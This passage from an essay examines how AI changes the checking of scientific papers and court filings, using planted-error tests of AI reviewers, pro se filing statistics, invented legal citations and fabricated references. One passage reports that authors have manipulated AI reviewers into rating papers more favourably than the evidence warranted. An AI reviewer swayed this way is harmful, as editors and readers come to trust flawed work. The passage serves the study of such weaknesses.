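Expert ratings cannot show which flaws every reviewer missed, so researchers plant errors in papers and count how many the AI finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 in copies of papers that team members had co-written.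 Biswas and colleagues planted 783 in papers from the previous AAAI conference.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) instead used 29 real errors, all faulty proofs or equations that had led to a published correction or a retraction.

| Test | Known errors | Found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in psychology | 71% |
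| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 in astrophysics | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 in machine learning | 81% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in machine learning | 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 in AI | 64% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 in mathematics and computer science | 90% |

These are the best results, and a careless setup does much worse. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, the models found between 12% and 61% of the astrophysics errors. With the short request, Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, read the paper and replied without running any code, and it found 29% of the errors. Detailed instructions raised that share to 61%.

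Claude Code could open the papers that an article cited, but it never did, even with detailed instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, has to open them, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. The typical problem for Wikipedia's editors is now a real source that doesn't support the claim, so they would need a checker that has to open the sources.

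Organising the work helped Google's tool even more. One call to the model Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors. The full system, which found 26, uses the same model but divides the paper into parts, uses more computation on the hard ones and merges the results. This figure may be a little high, because people had already found all these errors and the model's training data may have included some of the corrections.

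AI can also find a single fatal flaw in a long technical argument. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe a cryptography preprint that claimed a breakthrough in making short proofs that a computation is correct. They told an AI model to review the paper, look for mistakes in its own review, and revise the review twice. The model found that a definition required two summaries of a proof to match every time, while the paper's construction made them match only with high probability. The security argument depended on the stricter requirement. Two outside experts confirmed that the flaw was fatal, and the preprint's authors added a note saying so. The review also raised some less relevant points.

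An argument is obfuscated when it has a flaw that the checker can't feasibly find. A better checker will therefore expose some arguments that used to be obfuscated, although a better arguer may produce new ones.

Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and about having reported every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. An editor could deal with some omissions by requiring authors to fill in a form, since software can easily detect an empty field.

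### Two kinds of false alarm

A checker's false alarm rate can mean either the share of its flags that are wrong or the share of sound papers it flags. The first can be low while the second is close to 100%.

Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 possible mistakes that their checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). But the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers they gave it. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, and only about three were clearly false. Most mistakes in papers are minor, but most papers contain some, so a journal that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would publish almost nothing.

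*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three freely available models, when asked the crude question of whether published articles contained "clear errors", answered yes for most of them, and one answered yes for almost all. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal.

Triage therefore has to depend on whether a mistake undermines the main result, which AI can judge reasonably well. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, Bianchi's checker marked 76 as potentially substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, with 62 marked by both.

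False alarms are most common in mathematics. Across the leading systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, 30% of the mathematical flags on the astrophysics papers and 67% of those on the machine-learning papers were clearly false, compared with 3% for general issues. Mathematical flags also take people the longest to check.

Authors can dismiss a false alarm faster than an editor can, because they know the paper. Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted to the machine learning conference ICML and the theoretical computer science conference STOC. Only 56% of the STOC authors who answered a survey said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual, yet 93% found it helpful. Among respondents, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said the tool had found a theoretical gap that took more than an hour to fix.

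### What a filter leaves for people

Suppose a venue receives 1,000 claims, 5% of them true, and an AI filter judges both true and false claims correctly 90% of the time. The filter passes 45 true claims and 95 false ones, and wrongly rejects five true ones. People have 140 claims to check instead of 1,000, but about two-thirds of the 140 are false.

| Claims | Share true | True claims passed | False claims passed | Total left for people | True claims lost |
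|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 45 | 95 | 140 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 135 | 85 | 220 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 225 | 475 | 700 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 15% | 675 | 425 | 1,100 | 75 |

The 5% and 15% shares of true claims are close to curl's confirmed rates in 2025 and in the spring of 2026. At the higher share, most of the claims that pass the filter are true, but people have over 50% more claims to check than at the lower one. If five times as many claims also arrive, people have 1,100 to check, more than the 1,000 that originally arrived.

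A better filter can't solve this, because 750 of the 5,000 claims in the last row are true. Even a perfect filter would leave people with those 750, more than five times the original 140. Filters can remove false claims, but a venue that receives too many true ones needs faster full checks or a way to decide which true claims matter.

The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. The tests with known errors suggest that a good AI system catches about 70% of flaws. In the first row, a filter that rejected 70% of false claims and still passed 90% of true ones would leave 330 claims for people to check. But a false claim may have several flaws, which gives the filter more than one chance to reject it.

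People who use a filter don't see the true claims it rejects, but they can estimate how many there are by fully checking a random sample of the rejected claims. In the last row, about 2% of the rejected claims are true, so a sample of 100 would contain about two. In the first row, the share is 0.6%, and a sample of 100 would more likely than not contain none, so the venue would need several hundred checks to get a useful estimate.

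### Many copies of the same checker

Since AI reviews are so cheap, a venue might try to catch the remaining flaws by running many of them. If one check finds a flaw with chance *d*, then *k* independent checks all miss it with chance

(1 − *d*)^*k*

With *d* at 0.7, a single check misses 30% of flaws, three miss 2.7% and five miss 0.2%. But copies of one AI system share its blind spots. If a share *s* of flaws is invisible to all of them, and each copy finds a visible flaw with chance *c*, the miss rate is

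*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)^*k*

This never falls below *s*, however many copies the venue runs.

Litvak provides realistic values for *s*. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so *s* is about 0.3 for copies of the best system, which missed 29 of the 100 errors. Only the seven omissions escaped all eleven systems, so *s* is 0.07 when the systems are pooled. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been less than 2%. The table shows the effect of these values when each check finds 70% of flaws.

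| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed by different models (*s* = 0.07) | Missed by copies of one model (*s* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 7% | 30% |

The last column is too pessimistic for a well-organised system. Google's tool found ten more errors than a single call to the same model because it used the extra computation on different parts of the paper instead of repeating one request.

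Pooling also multiplies the comments that somebody has to read. The best system in Litvak's test made 51 comments per paper, and all the systems together made about 360, including duplicates. Checking the 51 at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, nearly as long as writing three reviews. In a similar example from Jayaram and colleagues, each pass raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, so a person has to go through about 100 issues to find one such error.

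Majority voting would cut the number of comments, but would also discard flaws that only one system finds. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

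Whether using several models helps depends on whether their answers can be checked. If a person or a program can quickly confirm a reported flaw, a venue should collect the reports from all the models, because only one model needs to spot the flaw. Otherwise the venue has to go by how many models agree, and they may agree because they share a mistake.

Forecasting provides another measure of how much they share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. If *k* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

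*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even a hundred are worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Some of the models' correlation may come from the events themselves, since forecasters who sensibly give an event a 30% chance will all be wrong in the same direction if it happens. The human figures also come from other questions.

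A second model from a different company may still miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly known connection. It also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. As AI improves, models will make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain. An editor who wants an independent second check should therefore test both models on papers with known errors and count the errors that both miss.

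Kim and colleagues found that reviews by different AI systems overlapped far more than reviews by different humans. They compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another, and the two made the same point in 21% of AI pairs and about 3% of human pairs. This sevenfold gap overstates the difference, because the AI reviews were half as long as the human ones and a match makes up a larger share of the pairs between two short reviews. After allowing for length, a criticism by one AI had on average about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a human's had about 0.3 in another human's, so the true ratio is closer to three.

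Having one AI reviewer on a human panel reduces the variety of criticisms only slightly. Another human also raised 26% of a given reviewer's criticisms, and an AI also raised 27%. An all-AI panel would lose more variety, because AI reviewers repeat each other.

Checks can catch more of the errors that other checks miss if they work in different ways. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested three ways of finding wrong values in materials data that software had collected from papers. Checking the values against physical laws found 33% of the errors with almost no false alarms, comparing several reports on the same material found 58%, and an AI audit found 72%. Together they found 81%, and 85% of their flags were correct. But comparing reports doesn't work for a material that only one paper describes.

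### Refuting many copies at once

Copying also helps checkers. If a thousand people ask the same AI system to argue for the same conclusion, many of the arguments will share a flaw, so one refutation can answer all of those arguments.

The venue in the earlier example receives 200 claims a week, which need 400 hours of checking, but it has only 100 hours available. If 150 of these claims were versions of ten arguments, checking the 50 unique claims and one version of each repeated argument would take 120 hours, at two hours each. Spending five minutes on each of the other 140 claims to confirm that it repeats one of those arguments would bring the total to about 132 hours. Verification pressure would fall from 4 to 1.3.

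This requires a way to recognise repeats. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of a tool that looks for earlier versions of a claim. The tool found every exact copy, nearly all paraphrases and about three-quarters of the results spread over several papers, with no false alarms. It was designed to find earlier work, but it could also search a file of refuted arguments. It did worse on scattered results, which suggests that it would more often miss arguments that authors had taken apart and rebuilt.

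A refutation shows that an argument fails, which doesn't make its conclusion false, and a later version may have repaired the flaw. If a new argument matches a refuted one, the venue could therefore send the author the earlier refutation and ask which step is different. This takes the venue a minute, and the author has to find the answer. Reusing an earlier acceptance is less safe, because a near-copy of a sound argument may have one altered step that makes it wrong. A venue shouldn't accept an argument only because it resembles one that passed.

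Mistakes in a refutation spread in the same way. If the venue wrongly refutes one of the ten repeated arguments, it rejects about 15 claims instead of one. It could make time for a second, independent check of all ten, which would add 20 hours, or about eight minutes for each of the 150 claims.

### When authors use the same checker

Many authors now run their papers through an AI checker before submitting them, as Google encouraged at STOC and ICML. This is good for science, but it makes the same checker less useful to journals.

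Suppose 1,000 papers each have a serious flaw, and a checker finds 70% of such flaws. If every author uses it and fixes what it finds, 300 flawed papers reach the journal. If the journal then runs another copy of the same checker, it will find almost none of the remaining flaws, because the first copy missed them too. The checker would still score 70% on a test with planted errors. A different model would help more. In Litvak's test, the other systems together found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one had missed.

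Jayaram and colleagues add that human reviewers may have to work harder too, because weak papers will no longer contain the obvious mistakes that used to give them away.

Some authors may try to mislead an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 papers and institutional records, reports that experimenters have induced AI reviewers to judge papers more favourably than the evidence deserved. It concludes that tests on fixed papers can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer is once authors can study it and adapt. The detection rates in this section all come from papers whose authors had not adapted to the checker, so they are probably too high for a journal where authors know which checker it uses.

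A journal can measure how often the papers its AI clears have serious flaws by having people fully check a random sample of recent submissions, including cleared ones, without telling them what the AI found. If the AI cleared 100 of the sampled papers and people find a serious flaw in 20 of them, a paper the AI clears at that journal has about a one in five chance of a serious flaw, whatever the AI scored on planted errors. The journal has to repeat the check whenever it changes models and as authors adapt to the AI. Newer models don't always find more errors. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and the older Opus 4.6 found 59, although a gap that small could be chance.

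## Keeping appeals open when filings are cheap

A journal can reject a paper without reading it, but a court usually has to rule on every appeal that meets its rules. Higher courts work from the existing record, so they mostly correct mistakes of law or procedure. Tribunals that hear appeals against government decisions, such as the refusal of a benefit, often re-examine the facts too.

### What keeps the number of appeals down

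Courts charge fees for appeals, and lawyers charge for the days or weeks they spend writing a brief. In most US federal civil cases, the loser has only 30 days to give notice of an appeal. In England and Wales, most appellants also need a judge's permission, which usually requires a real prospect of success. Higher courts defer to the first decision on many points, especially findings of fact, so many losers can expect to lose again. Once the appeals are over, the same people can't argue the same claim again.

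AI mainly replaces the lawyer's labour, which also makes deadlines easier to meet. Litigants no longer need a lawyer, who might advise them not to appeal. Fees, finality and deference to the lower court still apply, but deference deters only people who know their odds. Requiring permission to appeal still keeps weak appeals out of full hearings, but a judge has to read each application, and AI makes applications cheaper to prepare too.

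### More lawsuits without lawyers

The best figures concern new lawsuits in US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about twenty years, 11% of cases involved somebody without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives another 29,323 for 2026 up to May.

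Most of the additional self-represented cases were probably new, rather than cases a lawyer would otherwise have handled. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, 2,271 more than before, while cases with lawyers fell by 1,017. Even if all 1,017 had become self-represented cases, they would account for less than half of the increase.

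The $405 filing fee did not deter these plaintiffs. Courts waive it for those who can't afford it, but the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Plaintiffs who paid in full account for roughly three-quarters of the rise. The difficulty of writing a complaint had evidently kept out more people than the fee had.

Self-representation grew least in the cases that most resemble appeals. Shah and Levy divided case types by how common self-representation was before AI became available. It barely increased in the types where it had been rare. About 30% of those cases were requests for a federal judge to review a decision by an agency or another court, compared with 6% in the types where self-representation grew. Cohen-Sasson found that self-representation fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 in immigration cases.

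To win a review, a litigant has to find a legal error in an existing record, which is harder than telling one's own story. AI still struggles with long legal tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of a demanding benchmark. If AI gets better at these tasks, appeals could increase, as lawsuits already have. More lawsuits also produce more losing parties who may appeal.

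### How much of the rise AI explains

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, since most prisoners presumably can't use a chatbot. By 2025 self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. That is about the size of the whole increase. But most prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise whatever the cause. The comparison therefore does less to rule out other causes than it seems to.

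Measuring AI text in the complaints gives a lower figure. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints in two large categories for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words common in AI text. The share with high scores rose by 9.8 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The additional cases make up about 35% of all self-represented filings since then, so visible AI drafting could directly account for less than a third of the additional cases. Many other plaintiffs may have edited the AI's text or only asked it for advice.

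Estimates of AI text in court papers also vary widely with the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating detectors on filings with invented citations, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag writing by people working in a second language. Such errors are less of a concern in Shah and Levy's sample, where the detector flagged one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT and 18% of those from early 2026. But their sample includes complaints by lawyers, so it can't show how many self-represented people use AI.

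AI is probably the largest cause of the rise, since nothing else obvious changed in nearly every state at once. In individual courts, other causes can matter as much. Colorado's chief federal magistrate judge expects civil filings there to double to 7,000 in 2026, and Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes the increase to immigration petitions as well as AI.

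### Invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI "hallucinations" in filings, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It had 2,334 entries on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most entries involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

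Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes most of the decline to better AI. Some of that decline may disappear as late entries come in. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712 near the end of 2025, but 944 of the current entries date from before 2026, so Charlotin must have found many of them months later.

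The count leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. Charlotin warns, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the count does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. Coverage is also better for the United States than elsewhere. The total is small compared with the roughly 300,000 civil lawsuits that US federal courts receive each year, and Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

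Court filings can cite fewer invented cases yet contain more errors that take longer to find. In one British immigration case from 2025, Charlotin recorded one fabricated authority and four real ones that the lawyer had misrepresented. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to catch a misrepresentation, just as Wikipedia's volunteers have to read a source to catch a misuse of it.

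### What courts and councils say about the work

Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each motion, response and order. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87%. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers.

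Yet cases took no longer to finish. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, so judges and their staff must have spent less time on each document unless they worked longer hours. Shah and Levy did not measure how carefully judges read.

Judges disagree about how much of a burden AI-assisted filings are. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many other US judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them, because a self-represented litigant's handwritten complaint can be very hard to follow. But Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned in October that courts can't listen to unlimited irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Lawyers add to the problem too. Three Florida appeal judges rebuked a family lawyer for "frivolous,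 scattershot arguments" written with AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

Government offices face a similar problem when people challenge their decisions. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of agentic flooding from 11 jurisdictions, including planning objections and requests for information. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* reports that complaints to British councils that used to run to two pages now often run to twenty, and some reach 200. At three minutes a page, an official needs six minutes to read two pages, an hour to read twenty and ten hours to read 200. A writer in Computer Weekly estimated that having an AI agent write and submit a council tax appeal costs about 12p. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that the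 offices have had no extra budget for the work.

### Corrected errors and noise

Many people with a valid appeal never brought it, because a lawyer would have cost more than they stood to recover. If AI lets them appeal, officials' errors come to light more often, and officials have more reason to decide carefully the first time.

Federal outcomes give this some support. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, quarterly settlements rose from roughly 390 before AI to over 900 in mid-2025, and dismissals by a judge rose from roughly 1,200 to over 2,500. Outright wins stayed below 1%. There were about 3.1 dismissals per settlement before AI and about 2.5 among the additional cases, so the additional claims were apparently no weaker. However, defendants may settle weak claims because fighting them costs more.

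In Cohen-Sasson's comparison, judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with obvious signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law but won no more often. The two findings are compatible because flagged complaints made up only about 18% of the finished cases in this comparison, so the gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one percentage point. People who leave such signs in a complaint may also have checked it less.

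A court administrator deciding whether additional appeals are worth hearing needs to know how often those appeals succeed. Suppose a tribunal used to receive 1,000 appeals a year and upheld 300, and now receives 2,000 and upholds 400. The overall success rate has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the tribunal is correcting 100 more errors a year, so the additional appeals succeed 10% of the time. Whether that justifies the work depends on how long each appeal takes and how much a wrong decision harms the person concerned.

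The success rate can also fall because rushed panels miss valid points. A tribunal can check this by giving a random sample of appeals a full-length hearing. If 30% of those succeed and only 20% of the rest do, the shorter hearings are lowering the success rate.

Administrators should also track people who appeal without AI. If these people wait longer or win less often than similar people did before, the newcomers have gained partly by making them worse off.

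### Delay or shallower hearings

Suppose a tribunal has 1,200 hearing hours a year and hears 600 appeals for two hours each. Of these, 150 are valid. With two-hour hearings, the tribunal recognises 80% of valid appeals, so it corrects 120 errors. Then AI adds another 600 appeals a year, 60 of them valid.

If the tribunal keeps its two-hour hearings and takes appeals in order, half of each year's new appeals join the backlog. It could instead cut every hearing to one hour and recognise 60% of valid appeals. Or staff could spend 15 minutes sorting each appeal and give the 450 most promising a two-hour hearing. The last row assumes that sorting keeps 90% of valid appeals.

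| Policy | Errors corrected for people who would have appealed anyway | Errors corrected for new appellants | Total in the first year | Wait for a new appeal after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 120 | 0 | 120 | None |
| Two-hour hearings, in order | 60 | 24 | 84 | One year |
| One-hour hearings | 90 | 36 | 126 | None |
| Sorting, then two-hour hearings | 108 | 43 | 151 | None |

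If everyone gets a two-hour hearing, the tribunal corrects fewer errors in the first year than before, because weaker appeals take up half the hearings. The wait then grows by another year every year. One-hour hearings correct slightly more errors in total, but 30 people who would previously have won now lose. An administrator who looked only at the total and the waiting time would miss these losses. Federal courts may be in a similar position, since their cases take no longer but contain many more documents.

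Sorting corrects the most errors here, but only if it is accurate. If it kept 60% of the valid appeals instead of 90%, the tribunal would correct about 101 errors, fewer than with one-hour hearings.

### Whom each response burdens

Most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI, according to Shah and Levy. This burdens people who answer honestly, and judges learn little from the answers because careful and careless filers both use AI. A duty to check citations is more useful. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Anyone can check that an authority exists with free tools such as those Hicks describes, but checking that it is cited accurately takes legal skill, so an honest person without a lawyer may certify something false.

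Fines work best against people with money and a career to protect. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI errors, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Somebody with no money can ignore a fine that size, while a cautious person with a valid appeal may hear of it and give up. Judges also have to spend time on each sanction.

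An order against a repeat litigant affects far fewer bystanders. In November a Florida appeal court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing for himself in his case, after he had "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). But neither such orders nor submission quotas can do much about the overall load, because most complaints come from new people. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the complaints with signs of AI came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others.

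Quotas would also do nothing about the 200-page complaint. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in their complexity, and expect rate limits to help little with complexity. Length limits would help with long complaints. If councils capped them at five pages, officials would need at most 15 minutes to read each one. AI can shorten a document in seconds, so the cap would mostly burden people who write without AI and people whose cases really are complicated. Officials who need more detail could ask for it.

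Courts could also use AI to sort filings. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that some already use it for administrative and judicial tasks. But Shah and Levy say current guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with it, and they suggest relaxing such rules, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or even to a new lower court that relies mostly on AI.

Sorting harms people whose valid appeals look weak, perhaps because the appeals are unusual or were written without help. AI can safely group appeals by issue or check whether citations exist, since a judge still sees the case. Refusing a hearing is riskier. In the example above, the tribunal turns away 750 appeals, of which 21 are valid. AI would make it easy for everyone turned away to ask a judge for a ten-minute second look. If they all did, the judges would need 125 hours, enough time for about 62 full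 hearings. The tribunal could require a short statement of what the sorting got wrong, but AI can write that too, so the tribunal should plan for nearly everyone to ask.

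## Correcting the record afterwards

Readers can challenge a scientific paper for as long as it exists, whereas a court judgment is final once the appeals are over. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes several ways to check a paper's results. Reproducing a result means rerunning the same analysis on the same data, testing its robustness means trying other analyses on those data, and replicating it means asking the same question with new data. AI can greatly speed up the first two, but collecting new data still takes as long as the experiment does.

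### From a reader's doubt to a retraction

A correction often begins when a reader notices something odd, such as the same image in two papers about different experiments. The reader can write to the journal or comment on PubPeer, a website where people mostly report problems with published papers. The editor then asks the authors to explain and may ask their university to investigate. The journal may correct the paper, retract it or do nothing. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, note that isolated individuals do much of the detective work, and that some of them have faced legal threats. They also point out that universities have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own scientists.

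All this can take years. The average delay among retracted papers understates the wait, because it leaves out bad papers that have not yet been retracted. A rough estimate that includes them can be made from Richardson and colleagues' data on 2,213 articles that PubPeer users had flagged for sharing images with other articles, a sign that the studies did not happen as described. About 91% of the articles had appeared by the end of 2020, but journals had retracted only 34% by early 2024. More than half had therefore gone over three years without a retraction, though part of that time passed before anybody noticed the images.

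Journals can correct the record faster when they look for papers with a common origin. In 2023 most retractions came in batches of more than ten. At *PLOS ONE*, 45 of about 18,000 editors handled 1.3% of the articles but 30% of the retracted ones. The comparison is partly circular, because Richardson and colleagues singled out many of these editors for their retractions. Even so, an investigator who finds one fraudulent paper should check what else its editor accepted.

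### What a second look costs

Rerunning a paper's code is the cheapest check. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, cite an average cost of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, count 3 million new papers a year across all fields. If all of them had code, rerunning it at $365 per paper would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

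Reanalysis takes more judgment. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, needed 347 researchers to check 110 papers. Brodeur (2026) reports that when these researchers tried other analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. More experienced teams found the results less robust, which suggests that less experienced teams missed some problems.

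Collecting new data costs far more. NIH (2024), the main US funder of medical research, offered laboratories $50,000 per study to prepare for a replication, and accepted only preclinical studies that could be repeated within a year. The contractor that runs the experiment gets separate funds. A later NIH plan sets aside $20 million a year for replication centres. That would cover preparation for 400 studies at $50,000 each, with nothing left for the experiments.

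The largest recent effort in the social sciences is SCORE, a seven-year project (Saunders, *Half the Building Is Still Standing*) in which 865 researchers examined nearly 3,900 articles (Karolinska Institutet, *Half of social science results cannot be replicated*, 2026). SCORE researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and the findings of 49% held up (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). Most of the replications were almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original, so chance explains few of the failures. Some of the original effects may still be real but smaller than first reported. The results came out at least seven years after the original papers.

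### Paper mills and the doubling times

Richardson and colleagues combined experts' lists of suspected paper-mill articles into a set of 32,786. The yearly number of these articles doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles, 3.6 years for articles with PubPeer comments and 15 years for all articles.

If the first two trends held for five years, suspect papers would grow by a factor of about 10.1 (2^(5/1.5)) and retractions by a factor of about 2.9 (2^(5/3.3)). The number of suspect papers per retraction would therefore grow by a factor of about 3.5.

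Either trend could change. Richardson and colleagues project them from 2020 onwards, so the doubling times mostly reflect the years before ChatGPT. They also warn that some of the growth may come from people looking harder. Experts usually recognise paper-mill articles by text or images that appear in several articles. AI can write each article from scratch, so the number of suspected articles could fall even as fraud increased. Some paper-mill customers may also stop paying for papers that a chatbot can write for them. The number of retractions depends on a few large decisions by publishers, so a single publisher's clean-up can sharply raise the yearly total.

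The low share of suspect papers that journals retract is better established than either trend. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected articles that Richardson and colleagues could find in a large index. The researchers expect the share to end up at around 25%, presumably because the number of suspected articles is growing faster than the number of retractions. Some of the suspected articles may be genuine, but the researchers believe that most paper-mill articles have not been detected.

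Removing whole journals from the indexes that universities rely on has not stopped the trade either. A business called ARDA advertised guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. The index Scopus covered 39 of the journals on ARDA's 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them. ARDA took a group of dropped journals off its website in May 2021 and later replaced them with new ones.

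### References to papers that don't exist

A fabricated reference is much easier to confirm than a fabricated experiment, so journals ought to be able to correct it quickly. Maxim Topaz and colleagues used AI to search 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for such references and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026 (Columbia Nursing, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, 2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026).

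The system's precision was 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. False alarms are unlikely to explain the increase, because if they were equally common every year, they would make up a larger part of the low 2023 rate and hide some of the growth. The audit probably missed many fabricated references, because it checked only the 77% of references that carried a PubMed identifier (Practical Neurology, 2026). A reference to a nonexistent paper is less likely to have one.

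The 4,046 fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references…* (2026). They had acted on about 45. Some of the others were only weeks old, and publishers may not have known about the problem in many more, but they could have found out by running a similar check before publication.

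Journal editors disagree about when to retract papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two former editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who would retract all of them because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. One paper in the audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Topaz's rule would save sound findings, but somebody has to read each paper to apply it. A journal could start by fully checking any paper with a fabricated reference, since authors who never looked up one source may not have looked up the others. arXiv already bans authors for a year on this kind of evidence.

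The ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that real references described inaccurately or with bias are a bigger problem, one that Wikipedia volunteers and court clerks also face.

### Mass production from public health data

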